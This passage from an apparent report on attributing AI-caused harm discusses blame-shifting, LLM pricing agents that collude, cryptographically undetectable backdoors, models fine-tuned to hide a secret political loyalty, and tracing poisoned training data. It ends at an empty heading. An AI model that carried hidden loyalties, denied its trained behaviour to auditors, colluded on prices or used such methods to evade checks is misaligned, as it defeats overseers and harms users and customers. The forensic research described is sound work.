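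People may also use machines to excuse themselves in their own eyes. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) ran two experiments in which 5,639 participants chose between a donation that would help one child and a donation that would help seven. Participants could delegate the choice, and did so more often to an AI than to another person. They also rated AI's moral abilities more highly when they could delegate to it, particularly if the donation was real. Hüholt and Szech take this as evidence that people adjust their beliefs to justify passing on responsibility. If they are right, a manager who blames the model may sincerely believe that it was the better judge, which makes intent even harder to prove.

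### When the nearest person takes the blame

Automation can also do the opposite and concentrate blame on someone who had little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, called this a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure of the whole system, and the technology keeps its reputation.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he needed to lower it. French investigators listed the design of the plane's warnings and the crew's training among the causes, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and was replacing the sensors,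 but had not yet done so on that plane.

Elish found the same pattern after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Federal investigators then reported that the car's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that Volvo's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors nevertheless decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame because she had been looking down before the crash, but she was the only person prosecutors charged.

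Operators do not always take the blame. Elish gives the counterexample of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its display indicated that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so its operators had no way to notice the overdoses. The accidents became public only after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that operators are most likely to become crumple zones right after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has investigated properly.

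Experiments have since found a similar effect in a setting close to the lender's. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) described a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI system or another person. Something then went wrong, and nobody could tell which of the two had caused it. Across four studies with about 1,800 participants, people held the employee more responsible when the partner was an AI, by 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. They did so even when they imagined themselves as the employee. The researchers found that participants saw the AI as less autonomous and so shifted responsibility to the person, who seemed free to act differently. The stories were hypothetical, and the researchers did not register their predictions in advance.

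These results may fit with Feier's, because Feier's choosers handed over the whole task, while Nyilasy's employees kept working alongside the machine. Roles seem to matter in other settings too. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) swapped the roles of a person and an AI system in stories about hacking. When the AI had medium autonomy, participants put more blame on whichever carried out the hack.

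At the lender, the manager who set the target might therefore escape much of the blame. The loan officer who signed each rejection might take more than her share, even though she can't examine each score closely when she has 200 to approve in a day.

Victims can take some of the blame as well. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to an accidental harm. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the AI's user and the company that had deployed it. The AI's share moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted.

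### What the excuse is worth to an organisation

The sums in these experiments were small. Köbis's participants could gain at most 25 cents by lying, and nobody risked a job or a prison sentence. Larger rewards might tempt more people to try to avoid blame by giving an AI system a vague goal, but knowing that investigators could read their emails might deter them. The experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

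Many legal claims do not depend on intent. Nguyen and colleagues explain that to win a negligence case in the United States, a victim generally has to show that the defendant had a duty, breached it, and thereby caused harm that was closely enough connected to the breach. A company that deployed a model without checking it could lose such a case even if everyone involved meant well, and blaming the model might amount to admitting that nobody was supervising it.

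A vague goal therefore protects individuals better than their employers. The credit manager may keep her job and avoid prosecution for any offence that requires intent, while the lender pays compensation. The lender may also prefer this outcome, since negligence usually harms a company's reputation less than dishonesty does.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

In price-fixing, deniability can protect the company too. The main American law against it, section 1 of the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements, so two petrol stations may watch each other's signs and charge the same high price if each decides alone. If pricing software learns to do this, customers may pay as much as they would to a cartel, even though nobody agreed to form one.

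Economists call this autonomous algorithmic collusion, which *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) defines as prices or profits above the competitive level that algorithms produce without any human design to collude. The best-known simulation, by Emilio Calvano and colleagues in 2020, used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries actions and updates its estimate of what each one earns. Two programs set prices against each other for hundreds of thousands of rounds and settled on prices above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to undercut the other, the second program also cut its price, and both prices then drifted back up.

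Cartels punish cheating members this way, but economists disagree about whether such programs have learned a strategy or merely stopped exploring too early to discover that undercutting is profitable. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* also points out practical obstacles, since the programs need long training and competitors may be able to exploit them.

Language models do not need the long training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that pricing agents built on them quickly reached prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude, partly because the agents set prices to avoid price wars. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reported that agents selling several products in a simulated market divided the market between them, another cartel practice.

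In Fish and colleagues' experiments, seemingly innocuous phrases in the prompt substantially changed how far prices rose. A seller who wanted deniability could try a dozen harmless-sounding prompts and keep whichever earned the most. An investigator who read only the final prompt would find nothing wrong with it. The discarded prompts and the profits from each would be much better evidence that the seller knew what the wording did.

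Antitrust enforcers have so far relied mainly on evidence of what people said and shared. In 2015, the US Justice Department charged David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, with fixing prices through software, and he pleaded guilty. The case was simple because he and his competitors had agreed on the prices before writing code to carry out the agreement.

The department's 2024 lawsuit against RealPage, which makes software that recommends rents, was a harder case. The department alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private lease data, which the software used to recommend rents to all of them. To show that people understood the effect, the department quoted a landlord who called this "classic price fixing" and RealPage's own description of its products as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". Köbis and colleagues cite the second phrase and state that the algorithm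 engaged in unlawful price-fixing. The department's case did not establish that, because RealPage agreed in November 2025 to settle without admitting wrongdoing, though it accepted limits on its use of landlords' private data.

Hotel guests who sued over room prices in Las Vegas had a weaker case. A federal judge dismissed it in 2024 because they had not plausibly alleged that the hotels agreed with one another to use the same pricing software, or that the hotels had to accept its recommendations. An appeals court upheld the dismissal the following year. In all three cases, the plaintiffs could at least point to a shared program or an exchange between people. They would have neither as evidence if the sellers had used separate programs that each learned to keep prices high.

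## Can inspection of a finished model show that someone altered it?

An alteration is easiest to show when the lender kept a trusted copy of the model it approved. An engineer can compare checksums of the two files, ideally computed with a modern hash function, because nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. If the hashes differ, the file has changed, and subtracting one set of weights from the other shows which parts of the model changed and by how much.

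A mismatch does not prove tampering, because engineers often convert weights to a less precise format to make a model run faster, and this alters nearly every number. The investigator can repeat the conversion on the trusted copy and check whether the result matches the suspect file. If the two copies match without any conversion, nobody has altered the weights since the lender approved them, and the investigator should examine the threshold and the data feed instead.

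A match does not rule out tampering before the approval. If a clerk changed the labels in February and the lender approved the resulting model in March, the trusted copy contains the damage too. The comparison also fails if one person could replace both the model and the recorded hash.

When someone tampers with a model during training, no clean copy exists, so the investigator must judge whether the model is abnormal without a normal one to compare it with.

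### Backdoors that no practical test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that in some cases inspection cannot reveal that someone altered a model. In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making tiny changes to it, such as to the last digits of the amount requested. The company can then sell approvals. The bank tests the model on past loans and finds nothing wrong, because ordinary applications almost never trigger the backdoor.

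Goldwasser and colleagues define undetectability by comparing an honestly trained model with a backdoored one. A backdoor is *black-box undetectable* if someone who can only submit inputs and read outputs cannot find an input on which the two models differ. It is *white-box undetectable* if even someone who has all the weights and the training data cannot tell which model is which. "Cannot" means that no algorithm could do it in a feasible time, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The paper gives three constructions of undetectable backdoors.

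| What the attacker does | Models covered | Who cannot detect it | What must be hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a check for a digital signature | Any classifier | Someone who can only query the model | Reversing some function that is easy to compute |
| Tampers with the random numbers used in training | Networks with one hidden layer, built by a method called random Fourier features | Someone with the weights and training data | Problems about grids of points in many dimensions, which also underlie newer encryption standards |
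| Tampers with the random numbers used in training | Networks with one hidden layer of a common type (ReLU) and random features | Someone with the weights and training data | Finding a faint pattern in a mass of random data |

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can verify. The backdoored model has an added check that treats part of each input as a possible signature and overrides the normal decision if the signature is valid. An auditor could send the model queries for years without guessing a valid signature. Someone who studied the weights might still notice the check, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it there.

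In the other two constructions, the company runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Those numbers still look random to anyone without the key. The company could therefore prove that it used the agreed program and data and still have planted a backdoor.

These two constructions also have a weakness that could help an investigator. The random Fourier features version adds the same secret key to every input, so anyone who has both the original and altered versions of one application can subtract one from the other to recover the key. If the lender saved the altered application and a customer kept the original, an investigator could use the two files to expose a backdoor that no inspection of the model would find.

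### Why real backdoors may be easier to find

The theorem shows that some backdoors escape every feasible test, but it does not cover backdoors planted in other ways. Its white-box results apply to networks with one hidden layer, whereas large language models have dozens, and training usually adjusts the random starting weights that the attacker chose. Goldwasser and colleagues call the white-box results a proof of concept. They also thought that data poisoning would probably leave detectable traces.

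The random Fourier features backdoor, one of the white-box backdoors, is weaker than it first appeared. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that someone without the key can manipulate the model even more effectively than the company that planted the backdoor. The backdoor would therefore give the company no special power.

Later researchers have removed some of the limits. Bogdanov and colleagues planted backdoors in deep networks, and no test could reliably detect these backdoors, even with unlimited computing power. However, the network's first layer has to be random and stay fixed during training, and the backdoor only makes two different inputs produce almost the same output. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extended white-box undetectability to ordinary image classifiers,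 although its proof compares the backdoored model with a copy that has random noise added to its weights. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models, but it relies on a way of scrambling programs that remains far from practical. Bogdanov and colleagues add that honest models would have to contain scrambled programs too, which would look odd today.

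None of these attackers relies on poisoned data alone. This matters because, as Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, an attacker who works only through the labels of training examples cannot teach a model a rule that is too hard for an investigator to learn. The attacker has to supply enough examples for the model to learn when to misbehave, and anyone else with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule.

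Kaneko tested this with four language models and secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on a single secret position in the list, the attacker's models learned to recognise triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the investigator's with 85% to 93%. When the rule depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both sides were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing.

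This helps only an investigator who already has many examples of inputs that do and do not set off the backdoor. Kaneko's result is about reconstructing the rule, so it does not help someone who is unaware of a backdoor to find it. The proof also excludes attackers who tailor the poisoned inputs to a secret key. Still, it implies that a stranger who puts text on public websites probably cannot give a model a cryptographically hidden backdoor. People who train the model or can edit its weights can plant one, and they often control its training records too.

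### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The lender may care more about safe decisions than about whether someone altered the model. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare defending a model to washing your hands. Soap removes germs without anyone having to see them, and does no harm if there are none.

They illustrate the idea with a faulty program that adds numbers and gets 15% of sums wrong. To add 20 and 30, the user picks a random number, say 7, asks the program for 20 + 7 and 30 − 7, and then asks it to add the two answers. The chance that any of these three calls goes wrong is at most 45%. Repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. An attacker who corrupted 20 + 30 specifically gains little, because the program is hardly ever asked to compute that sum.

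The same trick can protect a model whose correct answers have enough mathematical structure. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that it works when the answers are close to a linear or polynomial formula, or to certain simple yes-or-no rules such as short decision trees. A basic credit score might qualify, but nobody has shown that a chatbot's answers would. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real systems.

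Simpler methods are less dependable. The 2022 paper suggested adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers, but that works only if the lender knows roughly how much the attacker changes an input. The paper also showed that an attacker can build a network that further training does not change at all, so retraining the suspect model a little may not undo the tampering.

Successfully cleaning a model in this way does not show whether anyone had planted a backdoor, because the lender would follow the same procedure on a clean model. The attacker loses control of the model but can still deny any tampering. A lender that may want to investigate later should therefore keep the original file.

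### Looking for a secret loyalty

Cryptographically hidden backdoors are still mostly theoretical, but an ordinary audit can fail simply because the auditor does not know what to ask about.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, fine-tuned the language model Qwen 2.5 at three sizes, from 1.5 to 32 billion weights, to secretly favour one politician. When a user expressed extreme views that could help this politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant. At every size, the loyalty appeared in about 70% of new test conversations where it should have. In conversations about another politician, it appeared at most once in 100 tries.

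Lamerton and Roger then tried to find the loyalty without examining the weights. They used five techniques:

- asking the model directly;
- writing the start of its answer for it;
- writing the start of its private reasoning;
- having it continue raw text outside the chat format;
- letting it write both sides of a conversation.

They collected 30 responses from each model with each technique and repeated the tests with different amounts of inside knowledge.

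No technique found the loyalty unless the auditor knew which politician benefited, even when the auditor knew what kind of conversation triggered it. When the auditor did know the politician, the best result was 17% (5 of 30 responses), from asking the middle-sized model directly. A sample of 30 responses could miss a behaviour that appears 5% of the time, but it is unlikely that every technique missed it on every model by chance.

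Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated tool in which one AI system holds long conversations with another to bring out bad behaviour. Petri could not reliably separate the altered models from normal ones until it had both the politician's name and the condition that set off the loyalty. With both, the loyalty appeared in 40% to 50% of conversations with the altered models. But the unaltered version of the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations. An investigator who tested only the suspect model could easily mistake such answers for proof of tampering.

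The remedy is to compare the suspected beneficiary with controls. When Lamerton and Roger substituted four other politicians, the middle-sized model scored differently for the real beneficiary on three of Petri's four measures. This suggests that inspectors could search for a loyalty by trying every plausible beneficiary and comparing the results. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* likewise treats the existence of a specific beneficiary as an advantage for defenders, since an AI system that develops bad goals by accident need not favour anyone in particular. But checking 100 possible beneficiaries under 50 possible conditions, with 20 conversations each, would take 100,000 conversations.

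These audits may have failed partly because the loyalty appeared less often in Petri's conversations than in the researchers' own tests. The auditors were therefore sometimes looking for behaviour the model did not produce. Lamerton and Roger think an attacker with better training data could make the loyalty appear more consistently.

Checking the training data worked better than questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger trained three more models on datasets that were 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% poisoned. The loyalty still appeared in 56% to 65% of test conversations, but no questioning technique, even with the politician's name, found it in more than about 3% of responses. They then had another AI model rate 100 random conversations from each dataset from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. Of the conversations that received the top rating, five of seven were poisoned in the 12.5% dataset,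 three of five in the 6.25% dataset, and one of three in the 3.125% dataset.

The numbers are tiny, and the top rating missed some poisoned conversations. A random hundred from the most heavily poisoned dataset should contain about twelve, but only five received that rating. The poisoned conversations in this experiment were also openly violent, whereas an attacker might use examples that look harmless, as in subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from data that does not mention it. But one correctly flagged conversation gives an investigator a file to trace, which a suspicious answer from the model does not.

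### Audits that succeeded

In the best-known successful audit, the teams that found the problem also had access to the training data. Marks and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), trained a model to secretly pursue high scores from the automated graders used in its training, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams with the weights and the training data all found the objective. The fourth team could only query the model, and failed. Lamerton and Roger report that tools for breaking down the model's internal activity could recover the objective, while direct questioning never did under realistic conditions.

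Four teams and one model are a small sample. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test, with 56 altered versions of a language model. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or favouring a particular country, and the researchers had trained it not to admit this. An AI agent then investigated each version many times with different tools.

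The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its investigations using ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the suspect model then continued as raw text. This is black-box access because it does not involve the weights, but a customer with an ordinary chat account might not be able to do it.

White-box tools, which examine the inside of a model, helped only a little. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% among models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing. They made almost no difference for models that had learned from example conversations. The agent sometimes had useful evidence but failed to use it or could not separate it from noise.

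Even the 58% success rate overstates how much such an audit would prove. The agent could make ten guesses about each model, and Sheshadri and colleagues counted a success if any of them was right. An investigator who could tell a court only that a model had one of ten possible faults would have a weak case. Every model in the test also had a hidden behavior, so the results do not show how often the agent would have reported one in a model that had none.

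Other white-box methods have done well in narrower tests. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. These models beat all earlier white-box methods at extracting secrets that researchers had trained other models to keep, and matched or beat the best black-box methods on two of three tasks.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a way to inspect a suspect model without a clean copy, by comparing it with a panel of other models. The researchers gave two models three deliberately silly objectives, such as promoting an invented dessert. They found patterns of internal activity that were 5 to 22 times as strong when the model pursued its objective as when it answered ordinary questions. Suppressing those patterns reduced the behaviour from 100% of the test answers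 to none.

That last step shows that the pattern helps to produce the behaviour. An investigator who had already seen the lender's chatbot recommend a particular broker could use this step to show that the recommendation came from the model itself rather than from something in the customer's question. But the researchers knew which questions would bring out each objective, and an auditor who has never seen the behaviour would not.

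In all of these experiments, researchers planted the behaviour by fine-tuning a model on a narrow task. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results can vary a lot with the training method, and that success may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. A tool that is good at detecting a quick fine-tune might be much worse at detecting a loyalty that developed over months of training.

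### Does a hidden behaviour show intent?

An audit showing that a company's chatbot favours its founder would not show that anyone intended this, just as Grok's searches for Musk's opinions did not. The people who rated the chatbot's answers may have preferred those that agreed with the founder. A better auditing tool would find the same favouritism whether or not anyone intended it.

Even a trigger can arise by accident. Researchers call this a *natural trojan*, and the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on detecting backdoors, has a section on natural trojans in language models. Ordinary classifiers also have *adversarial examples*, inputs with small changes that flip a decision for no good reason. If the lender finds that a slightly different address turns a rejection into an approval, it may have found only an adversarial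 example.

Some backdoors would be very hard to pass off as accidents. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that anyone who finds a natural adversarial example can use it, whereas a planted backdoor requires a key. A training accident would not plausibly produce a model that checks digital signatures. This kind of backdoor is the hardest to find by querying a model, but it might also be the hardest to deny once someone has found it in the weights.

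The key could also help identify the culprit. Bogdanov and colleagues note that a trainer could use such a key to prove who trained a model, because nobody else could work it out from the finished weights. For the same reason, if investigators found the key on an engineer's laptop, she could not credibly say that she had discovered it by experimenting with the model, though she could still say that someone had sent it to her.

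Most hidden behaviours leave weaker evidence. One possible sign of tampering is how precisely a behaviour is targeted. Lamerton and Roger trained one version of their middle-sized model without examples of when not to be loyal, and a second AI model judged that this version supported the wrong politician in 19 of 100 tests. Many of those politicians had similar politics to the intended one. The version trained with those examples supported the wrong politician in none of 100 tests. An accidental loyalty might also spread to similar people, so a sharply limited one could suggest that somebody set the limits. No one appears to have tested this on loyalties that arose by accident.

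Investigators can also check whether other models behave the same way. If several companies' models favour the same person, the likely cause is public text that they all learned from. If only one company's model does, the cause is probably in that company's own data or training, and it could be either a mistake or sabotage.

Who the model favours can also be evidence of tampering. A model could easily learn from the web to favour a famous chief executive, but it would be strange for it to favour a junior engineer whose name hardly appears there. That would suggest an insider altered the model, though perhaps to get the engineer into trouble.

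A model's denials are less useful as evidence of tampering. Many of Sheshadri and colleagues' models readily confessed until the researchers trained them not to, so a model that keeps denying what it plainly does may have had similar training. But Lamerton and Roger's models also revealed nothing when questioned directly by auditors who didn't know which politician benefited, and their paper describes no separate training against confession.

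If the developer saved copies of the model during training, investigators can run the same test on each copy. If a loyalty is missing from one copy and present in the next, it must have appeared between them, which narrows the search to the data and code used in that period. This may be the most useful thing inspection can contribute, because investigators can then compare when the behaviour appeared with what people were working on at the time.

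The suspect may still have a plausible innocent explanation. The engineer might say that she built a disloyal model as a safety experiment, and that some of its conversations ended up in the main training data by mistake. Researchers do build such models, and Sheshadri and colleagues published theirs along with the data used to train them. To test her account, investigators would need to know whether the experiment existed before the loyalty appeared, whether its conversations match those in the training data, and who copied them there.

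## Can a harmful behaviour be traced to the training data that caused it?

Investigators could check the engineer's story if they found the conversations that taught the model its loyalty, but they might have to pick those conversations out of millions. *Traceback* means working back from a model's harmful output to the training examples that caused it. If it works, it helps with the second step of attribution, which is to show that a change caused the harm.

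Finding the responsible examples by trial and error is impractical. An investigator could retrain the model without one suspicious example, but the harmful output would usually remain because poisoned examples work as a group and the others would still be there. She could remove whole groups instead, but even 100 examples can form more than a million trillion trillion groups.

### Discarding the innocent examples

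Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021), in *Poison Forensics*, named this the poison traceback problem and proposed the first method for solving it. Their method starts from one wrong decision, such as a model reading a stop sign as a speed limit because someone put a yellow sticker on it. It then discards innocent examples until only the guilty ones remain:

1. Estimate how each training example affected the model, by calculating how the weights would shift if the model had to unlearn that example.
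2. Sort the examples into two clusters, so that those with similar effects end up together.
3. Make a copy of the model unlearn one cluster, by training it to favour no particular answer on those examples while still getting the rest right.
4. Show the copy the stop sign. If it is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, the cluster was not responsible, so discard it.
5. Repeat with the remaining examples until there is nothing left to discard.

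Shan and colleagues tested a method for tracing a model's wrong decisions to poisoned training data. They used six kinds of poisoning on image classifiers and a malware detector, and traced 1,000 wrong decisions for each combination of attack and dataset. In the worst result, 98.4% of the examples the method flagged were poisoned (its *precision*), and it found 96.8% of all the poisoned examples (its *recall*). A search took between two minutes and three and a half hours.

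The poisoned examples that the tracing method missed may not have mattered much. In one attack, a pair of glasses made a face recognition system misidentify the wearer, and the method missed about 3% of the poisoned photos. When the researchers repeated the attack without those photos, the attack's success rate fell by only 0.08%. Leaving out the same number of poisoned photos at random reduced it by 1.02%.

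These were favourable conditions, however. The backdoor attacks on images poisoned a tenth of the training data, far more than a careful attacker would need. The method also assumes that the attacker changed only the data. If an insider also edited the training code or the weights, investigators could end up searching the dataset for a cause that isn't there.

### Scoring each example's influence

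Another approach scores every training example by how far it pushed the model towards the harmful output. During training, the algorithm computes a *gradient*, a list of numbers showing how the model's error on an example would change if each weight rose slightly on its own. A setting called the *learning rate* controls how far the algorithm then moves the weights to reduce that error.

An investigator can compute a gradient for the harmful output too, treating it as if it were the correct answer. If it resembles the gradient of a training example, then training on that example also made the harmful output more likely. To measure the resemblance, she multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives their *inner product*. She does this for several *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved during training, and adds up the results:

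influence of example z on harmful output h = Σₜ ηₜ ⟨∇ℓ(θₜ; z), ∇ℓ(θₜ; h)⟩

Here θₜ denotes the weights at checkpoint t, ηₜ the learning rate at that checkpoint, ∇ℓ a gradient, and the angle brackets the inner product. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) credits the formula to earlier work by Pruthi and colleagues.

Suppose the lender's model had only two weights. A wrongful rejection has the gradient (3, 1) at one checkpoint, and a loan with a changed label has the gradient (2, −1). Their inner product is 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5. With a learning rate of 0.01, one training step on that loan would reduce the model's error on the rejection by about 0.05, so the rejection would become more likely. Another loan with the gradient (−1, 2) has an inner product of −1 with the rejection, so training on it would make the rejection slightly less likely.

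The lender can compute the full score only if it kept the checkpoints, the learning rates and either the training examples or their gradients. If it kept the data but only the finished model, it can still compute the score for the end of training, but may miss an influence that was strongest earlier. Rose and colleagues warn that even saved checkpoints may not capture the moment when the model learned the attack if they are evenly spaced.

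Storing every gradient is rarely practical. For a model with a billion weights, a million examples and ten checkpoints, the gradients would take up about 20 million gigabytes at two bytes per number. Rose and colleagues therefore use only the gradients for the model's last layer or two and compress each one with a random projection, which roughly preserves inner products. If each compressed gradient had 1,000 numbers, the total would fall to about 20 gigabytes.

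Such a record would still work after the lender deleted the data, as privacy law might require. But the investigator would see only that loan 48,211 had a high score, and could not read the loan itself.

### Tracing code by what it resembles

Most large training pipelines store no gradients. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, designed CodeTracer for this situation. The tool applies to models that autocomplete code. An attacker can plant files in the training data so that such a model suggests insecure code, such as code that doesn't check whether a website is genuine.

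CodeTracer starts from a reported unsafe code suggestion. First, a language model writes a "fingerprint", which describes what the unsafe code does and the different forms it could take. The tool then splits every training file into functions, compares them with the unsafe code and keeps the 500 files with the closest matches. Finally, a language model checks whether each of those files does the unsafe thing the fingerprint describes.

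Gao and colleagues usually hid 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. Across eight attacks and three kinds of security flaw, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files, while Shan's method missed 17% to 89%. Gao and colleagues explain that poisoned code resembles ordinary code too closely to form a separate cluster. The other nine methods they compared also did badly, but several were built for different jobs, such as finding which retrieved document influenced a chatbot's answer.

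CodeTracer looks for resemblance, which is weaker evidence of causation than a gradient. A programmer who made the same security mistake years ago, with no thought of AI, could have written a file that matches the fingerprint. Gao and colleagues partly addressed this by removing the traced files and measuring the attacks again. Success rates fell from between 17% and 89% to at most 3%. This suggests the traced files included the cause, but does not show that every one of them contributed.

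### Why most flagged examples can be innocent

Suppose a tool flags all 20 poisoned files and wrongly flags 0.1% of the 80,000 clean ones. That adds 80 clean files, so only 20 of the 100 flagged files are poisoned. Someone who picked a flagged file at random and accused whoever wrote it would be wrong four times out of five.

CodeTracer did somewhat better. In the tests with 20 poisoned files, it wrongly flagged between 25 and 72 clean ones. The paper reports its false-positive rate as 0.00 after rounding, but only about 22% to 44% of the flagged files were poisoned.

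Shan's precision looks much higher than Gao's largely because there was more poisoned data to find. In one of Shan's tests, about 5,000 of 50,000 images were poisoned, and 99.5% of the flagged images were among them. This means that roughly 25 of the 45,000 clean images, or about 0.06%, were wrongly flagged. With the same error rate and Gao's 20 poisoned files, fewer than a third of the flagged files would be poisoned.

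A list of 100 suspicious files is still useful because a person can read 100 files but not 80,000. Provenance can then help separate the malicious files from the harmless ones. If 80 of them came from 80 unconnected programmers and the other 20 came from one account in the same week, the investigator has good reason to look at that account. She should also check whether those 20 files simply copy a popular tutorial.

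### Tracing a contributor

Some tools trace the harm directly to whoever supplied the data. Rose and colleagues designed UTrace for organisations, such as hospitals or banks, that train a model together without showing each other their records. It scores each organisation by averaging the scores of its most influential examples (32 in the main tests), because an average over everything it supplied would hide a few poisoned records among thousands of ordinary ones.

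Rose and colleagues tested UTrace on image data from ten contributors. They set the accusation threshold so that ordinary mistakes by a clean model would lead to a false accusation about 0.1% of the time.

| Attack | Guilty contributors accused, when one was guilty | Guilty contributors accused, when four were guilty |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets (a visible trigger and false labels) | 99.8% | 95.5% |
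| Subpopulation (false labels for one group of images) | 72.2% | 24.0% |
| Witches' Brew (subtly altered images, true labels) | 50.0% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent (subtly altered images, true labels) | 35.3% | 0.2% |

For the Witches' Brew attack, UTrace always ranked a guilty contributor first, even when it flagged nobody. But ranking first is not enough to justify an accusation, because someone ranks first even when nobody has tampered with anything.

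UTrace has an important advantage over methods that rely on unlearning, because its gradient score for an example does not depend on how many other copies of that example there are. Suppose two banks supply the same poisoned loans, and either set is enough to corrupt the model. Each bank would look innocent if an investigator made the model unlearn only that bank's data, because the other bank's data would still cause the harm. Rose and colleagues showed that even perfect unlearning can fail this way.

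A related tool, FLForensics, covers *federated learning*, in which each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024) adapted the influence score by replacing each example's gradient with the changes a participant sent.

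This score alone can make honest participants look guilty. A bank in a region where many borrowers really defaulted will push a shared model towards rejections, much as a saboteur would. Jia and colleagues therefore compute a second score from an unrelated or even random input with the same label. An honest bank with many defaults influences both results, while an attacker mainly influences the one they targeted.

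When a fifth of the participants were malicious, FLForensics correctly classified at least 95% of participants in each of 15 tests. Across the three attacks on one image dataset, it flagged no honest participants as malicious, whereas a version without the second score flagged 11% to 13% of them. The necessary record took up between 3 and 22 gigabytes for these fairly small models.

Tracing became less reliable when an attack rarely worked. In one test, attackers sent poisoned changes only every tenth round, and the attack succeeded about 12% of the time. FLForensics still identified all the attackers, but it also wrongly flagged 10 of the 80 honest participants.

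Both tools protect privacy in ways that limit the investigation. The server in federated learning never receives anyone's training data, and UTrace is designed to withhold the scores of individual examples. Investigators may therefore be able to name a bank as the source but not show it a single bad loan record. The bank can reasonably ask to see one, but it may be the only party able to search its data.

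### How few documents an attacker needs

Harmful behaviour gets harder to trace to its source as training datasets grow, but poisoning the datasets may not get harder. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They planted documents in the training data in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack did not work with 100 documents.

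For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Those models were trained on about 260 billion *tokens*, the words and word fragments that language models process. If an average document has 1,000 tokens, that is about 260 million documents. A tool that wrongly flagged 0.1% of them would produce 260,000 false positives, so even if it also caught all 250, fewer than one flagged document in 1,000 would be one of them. CodeTracer avoids lists this long by never examining more than its 500 closest matches. Gao and colleagues report that it still worked with 8 million clean examples, though pre-training datasets can be much larger.

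Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and the result may not hold for a secret loyalty or for much larger models. However, when Souly and colleagues poisoned fine-tuning data to make a model obey harmful requests containing a trigger, they again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data.

They also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. So a company that keeps training its model may, without meaning to, remove the behaviour that investigators need as their starting point.

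### When guilty data looks harmless

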